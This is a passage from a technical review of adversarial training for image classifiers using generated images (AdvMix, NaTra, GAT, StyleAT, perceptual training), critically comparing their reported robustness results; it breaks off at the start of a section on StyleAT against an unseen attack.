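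AutoAttack would be easy to run on SAT because Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) provide trained networks in *SAT*, their public code for the method. The code includes scripts for PGD, Carlini-Wagner, occlusion and corruption tests, but not for AutoAttack. (*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports results for an unrelated method with the same abbreviation.) Until somebody publishes an AutoAttack result, SAT's lead over TRADES against attackers remains unconfirmed.

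SAT's results on natural corruptions are easier to believe, because gradient masking cannot inflate them. Its accuracy averaged 89.0% over the 18 corruptions, compared with 86.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for feature scattering. Most of the improvement came from noise, compression and glass blur. Under Gaussian noise, SAT raised accuracy from 78.6% to 90.4%. But ordinary training did better in fog (91.8% against 86.9%) and under contrast changes (92.1% against 88.9%). SAT therefore helped mainly against fine-grained damage, and did worse on some of the broad changes in appearance that people would call a change of style.

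## What does training on generated images do for a classifier?

Researchers can use a generator such as StyleGAN to change the lighting, colours or viewpoint of training images, and people can inspect the results. Most who have tried this report a large gain against the attack they trained on and a small gain on ordinary photographs. The gain on ordinary photographs is often so small that the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

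### AdvMix

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) introduces AdvMix, a method based on the idea that only part of an image's latent code determines its label. For a smile detector, the shape of the mouth matters but the colour of the light does not. AdvMix keeps the part that determines the label and replaces the rest with values that make the network fail.

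StyleGAN makes this possible because each layer of its synthesis network receives the intermediate vector $w$ separately, so the coarse layers can use one picture's vector and the fine layers another's. AdvMix keeps the coarse part $w_c$ of the training photograph and searches for the worst fine part $w_f$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{w_f \in W} L\big(F_\theta(g(w_c, w_f)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

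Here $g$ is the generator, $F_\theta$ is the classifier and $W$ is the set of fine vectors that ordinary latent codes produce. This is the usual min-max objective with a swap of style in place of pixel noise. The method has four steps:

1. Find a vector $w$ that reproduces each training photograph, by gradient descent on the differences in pixels and in a VGG-16 network's features. An extra loss term keeps the picture similar when its fine part is swapped for a random one. This step happens once per dataset.
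2. Draw a random fine part and combine it with the photograph's coarse part.
3. Adjust the fine part by gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss, keeping each entry within 0.03 of its starting value.
4. Stop as soon as the classifier errs, and train on that picture. Otherwise try again with a new random fine part, up to five times. If every attempt fails, use the original photograph.

The gradient steps can move each entry only slightly, so most of the visible change probably comes from the random draw. This makes the control experiment, RandMix, important, because it uses the same generator and vectors but accepts the first random fine part without any search.

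Gowal and colleagues first compared RandMix, which samples changes at random, with AdvMix, which searches for the worst case, on coloured handwritten digits. In the training set, each digit had its own typical colour, so a classifier could learn the colour instead of the shape. In the test set, the colours were random. With a simple linear classifier and only red, green and blue digits, RandMix reached 88.6% accuracy and AdvMix 85.1% when the generator's training digits were split equally among the three colours. When 99.9% of those digits were red, RandMix fell to 53.6% and AdvMix stayed at 85.0%, because random sampling rarely produced a green or blue digit, whereas AdvMix searched for them. Searching for the worst case therefore helps when the changes that matter are rare in the generator's output, and may do slightly worse than random sampling when they are common.

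The second test used CelebA, a set of face photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling. The fine layers were those that work at a resolution of 128 × 128 or higher. All figures are for unaltered test photographs.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 81.4% | 76.6% |
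| PGD, budget 8/255 | 95.2% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| RandMix | 96.7% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 76.4% |
| AdvMix | 97.6% | 92.3% | 85.7% | 79.5% |

AdvMix reduced the smile detector's error rate from 9.8% to 7.7%. It also beat RandMix by 0.9 to 3.1 points, so the gain doesn't come only from extra generated pictures. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the training and test faces differ slightly in fine style, and that AdvMix closes this gap. That is possible, but they did not measure the difference. PGD training lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons and raised it by almost a point in the other, smiling at the smaller budget.

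### Training with natural transformations

AdvMix's first step is slow because it runs a separate optimisation for every photograph. *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) presents NaTra, which instead trains an encoder network to find the latent codes of a whole batch in one pass. NaTra then adjusts the generator slightly towards those photographs and uses several latent codes per photograph to recover more detail.

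NaTra also chooses its changes differently, by looking for the directions in which the generator's latent codes vary most. A person can then move a slider to see what each direction does, such as turning the head or changing the background light. The trainer keeps the directions that are irrelevant to the task. The safe range differs a lot between directions. Head rotation looked realistic only between about −2 and 2, while the roundness of the face could go from −20 to 20.

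NaTra also sets the budget separately for each picture, raising it in small steps until the classifier errs or the budget reaches a cap. The larger the final budget, the more NaTra smooths the label that the classifier learns from. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, for example, the correct class keeps 90% of the label's weight and a random mixture of classes gets the other 10%. This is meant to prevent overconfidence, but it should also limit the damage if a large edit has changed what the picture shows.

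Wang and colleagues report that NaTra raised accuracy on five face-recognition tasks by 0.4 to 2.8 points over ordinary training. On LSUN photographs, it raised accuracy from 92.4% to 94.2% for cats and from 90.1% to 92.9% for cars. They call these gains robustness, although the test pictures were unaltered.

Their results are hard to rely on, however. They claim an improvement of about 8% over PGD-style training, but the largest difference in their tables is 2.25 points. On the age task, random changes to the latent code reached 81.8%, ahead of NaTra's 80.2%. The paper lists AdvMix as a baseline but leaves it out of the tables. The row for a reduced version of NaTra contains 97.56, 92.29, 85.65 and 79.47, the same four CelebA figures that Gowal and colleagues published for AdvMix. The second figure is for smiling in one paper and for gender in the other, so a coincidence is very unlikely.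 Two other baselines also share three identical figures. These may be copying errors that don't affect the main result, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to know.

### Generative Adversarial Training

Poursaeed and colleagues built Generative Adversarial Training (GAT) around their StyleGAN attack. StyleGAN generates a random picture, so the procedure doesn't need to invert any photographs. The attack changes the picture's style and noise variables until the classifier misclassifies it. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, and the attack continues against the updated classifier.

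The attack changes consecutive layers in small groups, such as layers 1 and 2 or layers 3 and 4, so that some pictures differ in viewpoint and others only in colour. The trainer adds a picture to the training set only if it fools the classifier in fewer than about ten steps, because pictures that need more steps tend to look unrealistic. For segmentation and object detection, where the attack uses SPADE instead of StyleGAN, GAT uses the first ten pictures made from each starting image.

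The table gives accuracy, except for object detection, where it gives average precision. Each pair of figures is for ordinary training and then GAT.

| Task | Clean images | Images altered by GAT's own attack |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9% → 89.5% | 0.0% → 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ, male or female | 95.7% → 96.2% | 0.0% → 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 76.4% |
| Segmentation | 67.9% → 69.1% | 2.7% → 60.2% |
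| Object detection | 39.0% → 40.2% | 2.0% → 33.7% |

The zeros arise because the attack continues until the classifier is wrong. With enough steps, it might also bring the GAT-trained classifier's accuracy close to zero. The 78.4% must therefore depend on a limit on the number of steps, or on pictures made to fool the original classifier, and Poursaeed and colleagues do not explain which. The figure shows that the classifier has learned something about this kind of change, but it isn't a worst-case accuracy.

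Accuracy on clean images rises by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The gains are small, but they appear on all five tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The step limit alone doesn't explain them, because clean accuracy on LSUN fell from 88.9% to 88.4% when Poursaeed and colleagues trained on pixel noise with a small budget and at most two steps. With five steps, it fell to 87.8%.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a network to tell cars from cats in LSUN photographs, then tested it on both LSUN and ImageNet. GAT raised accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet. They present this as better generalisation to new domains, but the gap in accuracy between the two datasets barely changed, from 2.8 to 2.7 points. The classifier therefore seems to have become slightly better at recognising cars and cats in both datasets, rather than less sensitive to the change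 of source.

These experiments lack a control like RandMix. StyleGAN learned from a large number of photographs, so its unaltered images might also improve a classifier. Without a classifier trained on those images for comparison, we can't tell how much of GAT's 0.6-point gain on LSUN comes from the attack.

### Do coarse style changes alter the label?

AdvMix changes only the fine layers. Gowal and colleagues assume that these do not affect the label, and warn that the coarse ones "may be label-dependent". They would accept other changes if the trainer were certain that the label stays the same. Poursaeed and colleagues reject the warning, writing that coarse style changes do not change a label such as gender, and that they can use every layer because they limit the number of steps.

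Whether changing a layer does harm depends more on the task than on the layer. Layers that affect the shape of a face could remove a smile, so the caution made sense for AdvMix's main task. Viewpoint is irrelevant to telling cars from cats, so Poursaeed and colleagues are right that changing it does no harm. Scenes are somewhere in between, because the middle layers can change the furniture, which is much of what makes a room a bedroom.

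The size of the change also differs between the methods. AdvMix replaces a whole set of fine vectors with those of a different random face. Doing the same with the coarse vectors would give the result that face's pose and perhaps its expression. GAT moves each style variable by at most about 0.04 from its starting value. A small step in a coarse layer can be safe even if a complete swap is not, so each claim can be true of its own method.

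The general claim that coarse changes never alter the label goes beyond the evidence. People agreed with the original label for 98.7% of the style pictures, but those pictures showed LSUN scenes, cars and cats. Poursaeed and colleagues use gender as their example but did not run the same check on faces.

AdvMix's assumption about fine layers has a similar weakness. AdvMix alters colours, which would change some of CelebA's forty attribute labels, such as hair colour. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of three of their four attributes because of sensitive connotations, so readers can't check whether any of the three depends on colour.

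### Why clean accuracy may rise

The usual explanation is geometric. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic pictures occupy a thin, curved surface among them called the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) distinguishes adversarial examples that leave this surface from those that stay on it.

A toy example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is 0 in every real picture, so the real pictures lie on a line. A picture shows a dog whenever $a$ is above 0, but the classifier has learned to return "dog" only when $a + 10b$ is above 0.5.

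Suppose a picture of a dog has $a$ = 2 and $b$ = 0. An attacker who lowers $b$ by 0.2 brings the score from 2 to 0, and the classifier is wrong. The new picture is off the line. Training can correct the error by reducing the weight on $b$, but this changes no prediction on real pictures, where $b$ is always 0.

If an attacker lowers $a$ from 0.7 to 0.4 in a picture of a dog, the picture stays on the line and still shows a dog, but the classifier is wrong again. An ordinary test set also contains dogs with $a$ between 0 and 0.5, which the classifier gets wrong without any attack. An adversarial example on the manifold is therefore an ordinary test error that an attacker has searched for, and lowering the threshold towards 0 corrects both the attacked picture and the ordinary ones.

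Stutz and colleagues tested this on synthetic pictures, whose manifold they knew exactly, and on handwritten characters, small pictures of clothing, and CelebA faces. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that others exist on it. Robustness to these on-manifold examples went together with accuracy on new pictures, and training on them raised that accuracy. Improving a given network's accuracy through better training, for example on more data, did not make it less robust to ordinary attacks.

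For most photographs, nobody knows the manifold, and a generator only approximates it. Training on generated pictures can therefore lower accuracy on clean ones. Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on the pictures from Song and colleagues' search of a generator's latent codes, which should also lie near the manifold. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA. On MNIST, the error rate more than tripled, from 0.5% to 1.8%. The training did improve accuracy on the adversarial pictures, from between 13% and 16% to about 85%.

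Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the losses to poor pictures. Song and colleagues search for pictures that two classifiers disagree about, and the easiest way to produce disagreement may be to make the picture worse. Wrong labels are another likely cause, since many of the digits meant to be 1s did not look like 1s to people. Both explanations fit the theory, because a distorted picture is off the manifold and a wrongly labelled one teaches the classifier a mistake. But they also make the theory hard to refute, because a rise in clean accuracy can be taken as evidence that the pictures were on the manifold, and a fall as evidence that they were off it. A proper test would need to measure how realistic the pictures are independently of their effect in training.

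Staying on the manifold may not be necessary. AdvProp trains on pixel noise, which leaves the manifold, yet its clean accuracy on LSUN was practically the same as GAT's. *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation* (2023) proposes on-manifold examples to help classifiers with data unlike their training data, but acknowledges that off-manifold examples had already helped with this.

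More recent work treats the manifold mainly as a security problem. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (*Pattern Recognition*, 2025) approximates the manifold of real pictures in two ways. On-manifold examples fooled classifiers, including adversarially trained ones, more often than off-manifold examples did. For synthetic data, the study proves that adversarial training concentrates on directions that leave the manifold and ignores those along it. This matches the toy example, where reducing the weight on $b$ does not correct the wrong threshold on $a$. The comparison on real pictures is less conclusive, because success rates depend on how large a change each attack may make, and a distance along the manifold has no obvious equivalent in pixels.

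In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li and Yin (2025) start with ordinary adversarial examples and use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore normal pictures, to pull them back towards the manifold of real pictures during training. This weakens the attack and makes the correct labels easier to learn. They report better robustness than earlier methods. Their approach suggests that training may benefit from staying near real pictures even without a full image generator.

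### Training on generated images and pixel noise together

Provable unrestricted adversarial training (PUAT) covers both the pixel noise and the changes of style that a classifier may face in use. Zhang, Yang and Sun (2023), in *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*, train the classifier together with a generator and a discriminator in an extended triple-GAN. The generator makes adversarial pictures from scratch instead of altering existing ones. It learns what natural pictures look like partly from unlabeled photographs.

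Zhang and colleagues claim that PUAT makes a classifier resistant to both kinds of adversarial example and more accurate on clean images. The gain in clean accuracy may come from the unlabelled photographs, since more data usually improves a classifier. A fair comparison would give the same photographs to a classifier trained without adversarial pictures.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a conflict. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) shows that a very small change $\delta$ to the picture raises a classifier's loss by about $\langle g, \delta\rangle$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the attacker may make any change up to a given length, the worst increase is proportional to the length of $g$, so a classifier needs a short gradient to resist pixel noise. Resisting colour changes instead requires a gradient at right angles to the colour directions,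 because only the part of $g$ along those directions matters when the attacker may change only colours.

But the gradient can't be zero, because the classifier has to respond to something that distinguishes the classes. Xie and colleagues write this as $\langle g, u\rangle \ge C$, where $u$ is a direction that matters for the task and $C$ is the response it requires. Measuring length in the ordinary way, the shortest possible gradients are

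$$\|g\| = \frac{C}{\|u\|} \quad\text{without colour invariance, and}\quad \|g\| = \frac{C}{\text{dist}(u, V)} \quad\text{with it,}$$

where $V$ is the set of colour directions and $\text{dist}(u, V)$ is the distance from $u$ to the nearest point in $V$.

For example, let $u$ = (3, 4), let the first axis be the only colour direction, and let $C$ = 20. The length of $u$ is 5, so the shortest gradient has length 20/5 = 4. If the gradient must have no colour component, its first entry is 0 and its second must be 5, because 5 × 4 = 20. Its length is then 5 instead of 4, which makes the classifier 25% more sensitive to small pixel noise. The conflict disappears only if colour plays no part in the task, because $u$ is then at right angles to $V$.

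The argument covers only very small changes and complete insensitivity to colour, so we can't use it to predict how large the conflict will be in a real network. Xie and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can be severe. On CIFAR-100, they trained two earlier methods on both pixel noise and colour changes. One kept 25.5% accuracy under an improved version of PGD, a pixel attack, but only 2.9% under a colour attack called ACE. The other kept 30.3% under ACE but only 4.7% under the pixel attack. TaFD predicts the kind of attack from the frequencies in the picture, then sends the picture through a part of the network trained for that kind. It kept 13.6% under the pixel attack and 37.4% under ACE, which is more balanced, though its accuracy under the pixel attack is about half that of the first method.

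### StyleAT

StyleAT, the training method that Shapira and colleagues published with BoundStyle in 2026, also combines the two kinds of change. It fine-tunes a working face recognition network and is meant to add resistance to edits such as ageing or a change of pose while keeping the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{edited}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{noisy}}$$

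The first uses unaltered faces, the second uses faces edited by BoundStyle, and the third uses edited faces with pixel noise added. The weights add up to one. They are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 for the ResNet network and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG, another network.

Each part is a triplet loss, which compares three pictures. The anchor $a$ and the positive $p$ show the same person, and the negative $n$ shows somebody else:

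$$\max\big(0,\; \text{sim}(n, a) - \text{sim}(p, a) + \mu\big)$$

The attack alters the anchor. The loss is zero once the anchor is more similar to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin $\mu$. If the similarities are 0.6 for the positive and 0.5 for the negative, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1.

For each batch, StyleAT does the following:

1. BoundStyle edits each anchor in three iterations, with a budget of 3, so that the network finds it less similar to the original photograph.
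2. PGD adds noise to the edited face in two steps of 12/255, with a budget of 24/255. The goal is to make the face less similar to the second photograph of the same person.
3. For each anchor, the trainer picks the most similar face of a different person in the batch. This is called a hard negative. Choosing it after the attack matters, because the edit may have moved the anchor closer to somebody else.
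4. The trainer adds up the three losses and updates the network.

Hard negatives also penalise the network for treating all faces as similar, which would otherwise be a way to resist every edit. With a batch of only 32 pairs, however, even the most similar stranger may not look much like the anchor.

The pixel budget of 24/255, three times the usual 8/255, is meant to counter the faint noise that DiffPrivate's edits seem to contain. Adding this budget hardly changed resistance to BoundStyle, so the conflict that Xie and colleagues describe does not show up strongly here.

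Training one network took four days on eight graphics processors, or 32 GPU-days. Inverting the training faces took another 4.7 GPU-days and adjusting the generator took 4.3, but both steps are needed only once. The two networks in the study therefore took about 73 GPU-days, not counting the extra runs Shapira and colleagues needed to choose the settings.

The table gives the share of same-person pairs that the ResNet still accepted when a white-box attacker used BoundStyle. DOA is an earlier defence that trains on faces with adversarial patches. Neither test set was part of the training data.

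| Data and training | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, undefended | 99.1% | 93.5% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| LFW, DOA | 99.1% | 94.9% | 80.6% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| LFW, StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| VGG-Face, undefended | 100.0% | 84.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| VGG-Face, DOA | 99.4% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 55.8% | 28.9% |
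| VGG-Face, StyleAT | 100.0% | 88.5% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 35.3% |

On LFW, StyleAT helped at every budget, and most at a budget of 2. At a budget of 3, accuracy rose by 11.2 points, or about 24 of the 216 pairs. Shapira and colleagues say that the confidence intervals for StyleAT and the undefended network do not overlap at budgets from 1.5 to 3. A rough calculation for ResNet at a budget of 3 gives intervals that overlap slightly, 44% to 57% with StyleAT and 33% to 46% for the undefended network. A gain of this size is still unlikely to be due to chance.

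The gains were smaller on VGG-Face. At a budget of 3, accuracy rose only from 34.6% to 35.3%, a difference of one pair out of 156. StyleAT was ahead at every budget, but the confidence intervals always overlapped. Results with RepVGG were similar at the largest budget, where accuracy rose from 40.5% to 54.3% on LFW and from 32.0% to 35.7% on VGG-Face. Shapira and colleagues do not explain why the benefit was so much larger on LFW than on VGG-Face.

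DOA mostly made results worse, by up to six points. Training on patches evidently doesn't make a network robust to an older face or a different pose.

StyleAT raised accuracy under BoundStyle by up to 33.3 points in the gray-box setting, where the attacker computes the edits on the undefended network. This was far more than simple image filters did. The largest white-box gain was 15.3 points, for RepVGG on LFW at a budget of 2, so about half of the best-case protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

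It is also unclear whether the network should accept all of these faces. At a budget of 2, the StyleAT-trained ResNet accepted 84.3% of the same-person pairs on LFW, whereas people recognised only 48.2% of the pairs they saw at this budget. The network may have learned to use signs of identity that survive the edit and people overlook. Or it may have learned to ignore features such as nose shape and face width, which would make it more likely to confuse two people who look alike. The acceptance threshold limits this risk for ordinary photographs, but Shapira and colleagues attacked only same-person pairs. The tolerance learned through StyleAT might help an attacker who edits a face to pass for somebody else.

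## Do the trained classifiers resist attacks they were not trained on?

An attacker can choose a kind of change that the defender left out of training, so accuracy under the training attack is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do in use. Classifiers trained against one attack and tested on another mostly resisted only changes similar to those used in training, with some partial exceptions.

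### Style changes against pixel defences

Xu and colleagues ran PGD and their feature space attack on networks defended against pixel noise. The table gives the networks' accuracy. The "decoded" column is for photographs that went through the attack's encoder and decoder with no change of style.

| Defence | Data | Unaltered | PGD | Decoded | Feature space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 41.4% | 77.4% | 7.1% |
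| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 8.6% |
| Pixel-DP, a certified defence | CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with domain adaptation | SVHN | 84.8% | 52.8% | 84.8% | 2.6% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | ImageNet | 51.3% | 12.5% | 54.0% | 1.3% |

All five defences kept some accuracy under PGD but almost none under the change of style. The decoder cannot be the reason for this near-total loss, because decoding alone lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

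The style attack fooled the PGD-trained network with changes far larger than those covered by PGD training, which are limited to a few brightness levels per value. On this network, the style attack's images had an average $L_2$ distance of 4.1 from the originals, compared with 1.5 for PGD. The result shows that robustness within the pixel budget does not extend to larger, smoother changes outside it.

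A detector designed for pixel noise did no better. It adds random noise to a picture and measures how much the activations near the network's output shift, because random noise affects PGD's carefully tuned patterns differently from ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 99.6% of PGD images, 0.95% of ordinary photographs and 0.04% of feature space images. On ImageNet it flagged 25.3% of feature space images, but also 19.2% of ordinary photographs. The attack had not been adjusted to evade the detector, so an attacker who knew about it could presumably evade it more often.

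### What a smoothing certificate covers

The StyleGAN attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier with randomised smoothing, a certified defence, from 63.1% to 21.7%. Certified defences come with a proof, and this result does not invalidate it.

The certificate comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose a copy of the picture with random Gaussian noise gets the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. The label then cannot change as long as the picture moves by less than

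$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

in $L_2$ distance. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested a classifier with $\sigma$ = 0.5. If 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, then $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, and the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. This is a small distance for a large picture. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening all of them by one level out of 255 moves it by about 1.52. A style attack that recolours a room or moves the camera changes the picture much more than this, so the certificate does not cover it.

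The certificate also guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If the attacker finds a picture of a bedroom that the smoothed classifier confidently calls a kitchen, the certificate guarantees the label "kitchen" within a certified radius around that picture.

The 21.7% probably understates the attack's strength. Poursaeed and colleagues stopped changing each picture as soon as the model erred, and they note that more steps would make the attack stronger. That model was probably an undefended network, which would make this a transfer test. If it had been the smoothed classifier itself, accuracy on the finished pictures should have been close to zero. With 400 style images, the figure is also uncertain by about four points either way.

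### Does training on style help with anything else?

Conversely, Xu and colleagues ran a small study of whether a network trained on style changes resists other attacks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested PGD, their own attack, the HSV attack (which shifts hue and saturation), and an attack that borrows the texture of another picture. The table gives each attack's success rate on 1,000 test images, so lower is better for the defender.

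| Training | Clean accuracy | Feature space | HSV | Texture | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Texture attack | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Feature space attack | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Feature space training cut the success rate of the feature space attack by about 27 points and that of the HSV attack by about 14 (Xu and colleagues round this down to 13). It cut the success rates of the other two attacks by only about seven points each, which Xu and colleagues count as no help. The gain against HSV makes sense because the feature space attack also changes colours. PGD training and texture training each protected against the other's attack, probably because the texture attack also produces fine pixel patterns, but both made the network slightly easier to fool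 with HSV.

Feature space training gave weak protection even against its own attack, which still fooled the network on nearly three quarters of the images. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by almost ten points, so training on style changes does not always preserve clean accuracy, though the StyleGAN experiments might suggest that it does.

Some of this weakness may come from limited computation. The network was trained for 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the other defences. Increasing the search from 50 steps to 200 during training reduced the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 73.7%, but doubling the steps to 400 reduced it by only another 0.4 points. A deeper network trained with 200 steps lowered the rate to 66.4% and was also more accurate on clean images. More capacity may therefore help, but searching beyond 200 steps probably won't.

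The tests also differed in difficulty. The feature space attack ran for 2,000 steps, whereas HSV tried 100 random colour shifts and fooled even the undefended network only 62.2% of the time. The PGD-trained network was trained with a budget of 8/255 but tested against PGD at 4/255. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 was 65.7% accurate under PGD at 4/255 and 43.1% at 8/255. The 44.2% success rate in the table would therefore probably have been much higher at the training budget.

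### GAT against five attacks

In a broader 2021 comparison, Poursaeed and colleagues trained six versions of their LSUN scene classifier and tested each with their StyleGAN attack, PGD, a spatial attack that bends the picture slightly, a recolouring attack, and a perceptual attack. A dagger marks the attack each version was trained on.

| Training | Clean | StyleGAN | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual | Average without † |
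|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5% | 78.4%† | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 42.1% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7%† | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 13.0% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6%† | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 14.0% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0%† | 4.1% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7%† | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1%† | 36.8% |

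The averages in the last column are recalculated from the individual results. The published average for AdvProp is 22.7%, but that includes PGD, which AdvProp trains on. Without PGD, the average is 14.0%, close to the average for ordinary PGD training. The published average for perceptual training, 36.5%, is slightly lower than the average calculated from the table. Neither correction changes the order of the top two methods.

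Training on a single narrow change mostly gave little protection against other attacks. The network trained on recolouring had 0.4% accuracy under the spatial attack, and the one trained on the spatial attack had 4.1% under recolouring. The main exception was training on pixel noise, which left the PGD and AdvProp networks with about 38% accuracy under recolouring. GAT had at least 28.9% accuracy under every attack. It also trained on the most varied pictures, with changes to fine detail, colour, furniture and viewpoint, which supports the idea that varied training helps a network resist attacks it has not seen.

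An average over attacks can still overstate robustness, because an attacker who can try all five will do at least as well as with the most effective one. That leaves GAT with at most 28.9% accuracy and perceptual training with at most 18.3%. The true figures could be lower, because different attacks may succeed on different pictures. The recolouring attack is "unseen" in that GAT never trained on it, but StyleGAN's fine layers also change colours, so recolouring was not a wholly new kind of change.

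### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual training is the main rival to GAT in this table, and it pursues the same goal without an image generator. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept the min-max objective but changed what the budget measures:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' :\; d(x, x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance between the two pictures' features in a network, as in LPIPS. The attacker may change the pixels in any way, as long as the features stay close. The reasoning is that faint noise, a mild shift in colour and a slight bend in the picture all have small perceptual distances, even though each needs a different pixel budget. Training against everything within the perceptual budget should therefore give some protection from each of these attacks without the defender having to list them.

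Bringing a picture back within this distance limit is harder than clipping pixel values, because the distance is computed through a whole neural network. During training, the attack instead adds a penalty when the distance exceeds the limit, much as AdvGAN penalises patterns that are too large.

The results in the table fit this reasoning well. Perceptual training did at least about as well under PGD, spatial changes and recolouring as under its own attack. It did worst, at 18.3%, under the StyleGAN attack, which can move a bed or the camera. Such changes produce a large feature distance, so perceptual training never included them.

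GAT and perceptual training can be compared directly only on the three attacks that neither method trained on. GAT averaged 46.5% on them and perceptual training averaged 43.0%. Nearly all of GAT's lead came from recolouring. Perceptual training was ahead by 0.7 points under PGD.

GAT also started from much higher clean accuracy, which explains its lead under attack. Under PGD, GAT kept 44% of its clean accuracy and perceptual training kept 55%. Under the spatial attack, they kept 53% and 64%, and under recolouring the shares were almost equal. Perceptual training seems to have reduced the effect of these attacks at least as much as GAT did, but made the classifier worse on ordinary photographs. GAT's combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is still better for someone who has to use the classifier.

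GAT did nearly as well as perceptual training under the perceptual attack (28.9% against 30.1%), while perceptual training did far worse than GAT under the StyleGAN attack. This is the best evidence in the table for training on large, realistic changes. But GAT's developers trained and tested all six classifiers, and they may have tuned the other methods less carefully. Poor tuning could explain why the perceptually trained network reached only 30.1% accuracy under the perceptual attack.

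### Can StyleGAN training really give 39.4% under PGD?

GAT's 39.4% under PGD is the most surprising figure in the table, because GAT never trained on pixel noise. Poursaeed and colleagues do not give the perturbation budget, number of steps or step size for this test.

The perturbation budget alone could account for almost any accuracy, because every classifier looks robust when the budget is small enough. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results, a network with ordinary training had an accuracy of 57.9% under PGD at 1/255, 8.9% at 2/255 and 0.1% at 4/255. LSUN pictures are much larger than CIFAR-10 ones, so we can't infer from these figures which budget the LSUN test used.

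In the table's other rows, the same PGD test reduced accuracy to 3.1% for the network trained on spatial changes and 7.3% for the one trained on recolouring. The attack was evidently strong enough to break classifiers without pixel training, so a tiny budget cannot explain why GAT resisted it.

GAT may have learned real resistance to fine noise. Half of its attack alters StyleGAN's noise inputs, which change fine detail all over the picture. Xu and colleagues' network trained only on changes to feature statistics, without such noise, and PGD still fooled it 92.7% of the time. This difference fits the explanation, although the two studies also differ in data, network and probably budget. One test would be to train one classifier on StyleGAN's noise changes alone and another on its style changes alone.

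Gradient masking is the other possibility. Feature scattering did far worse under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a good PGD result alone does not rule out masking. The missing tests, which take fairly little compute, are PGD with many more steps and several random starts, noise computed on another network, and a search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack includes most of these. The 39.4% is promising, but its margin of error is unknown until someone runs such tests at a stated budget.

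### StyleAT against an unseen attack

StyleAT, a face recognition defence by Shapira and colleagues, provides a newer test. It trains on BoundStyle's StyleGAN edits but not on DiffPrivate, an attack that uses a diffusion model. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that the ResNet accepted at the three largest budgets when the attacker used DiffPrivate and knew the defence.

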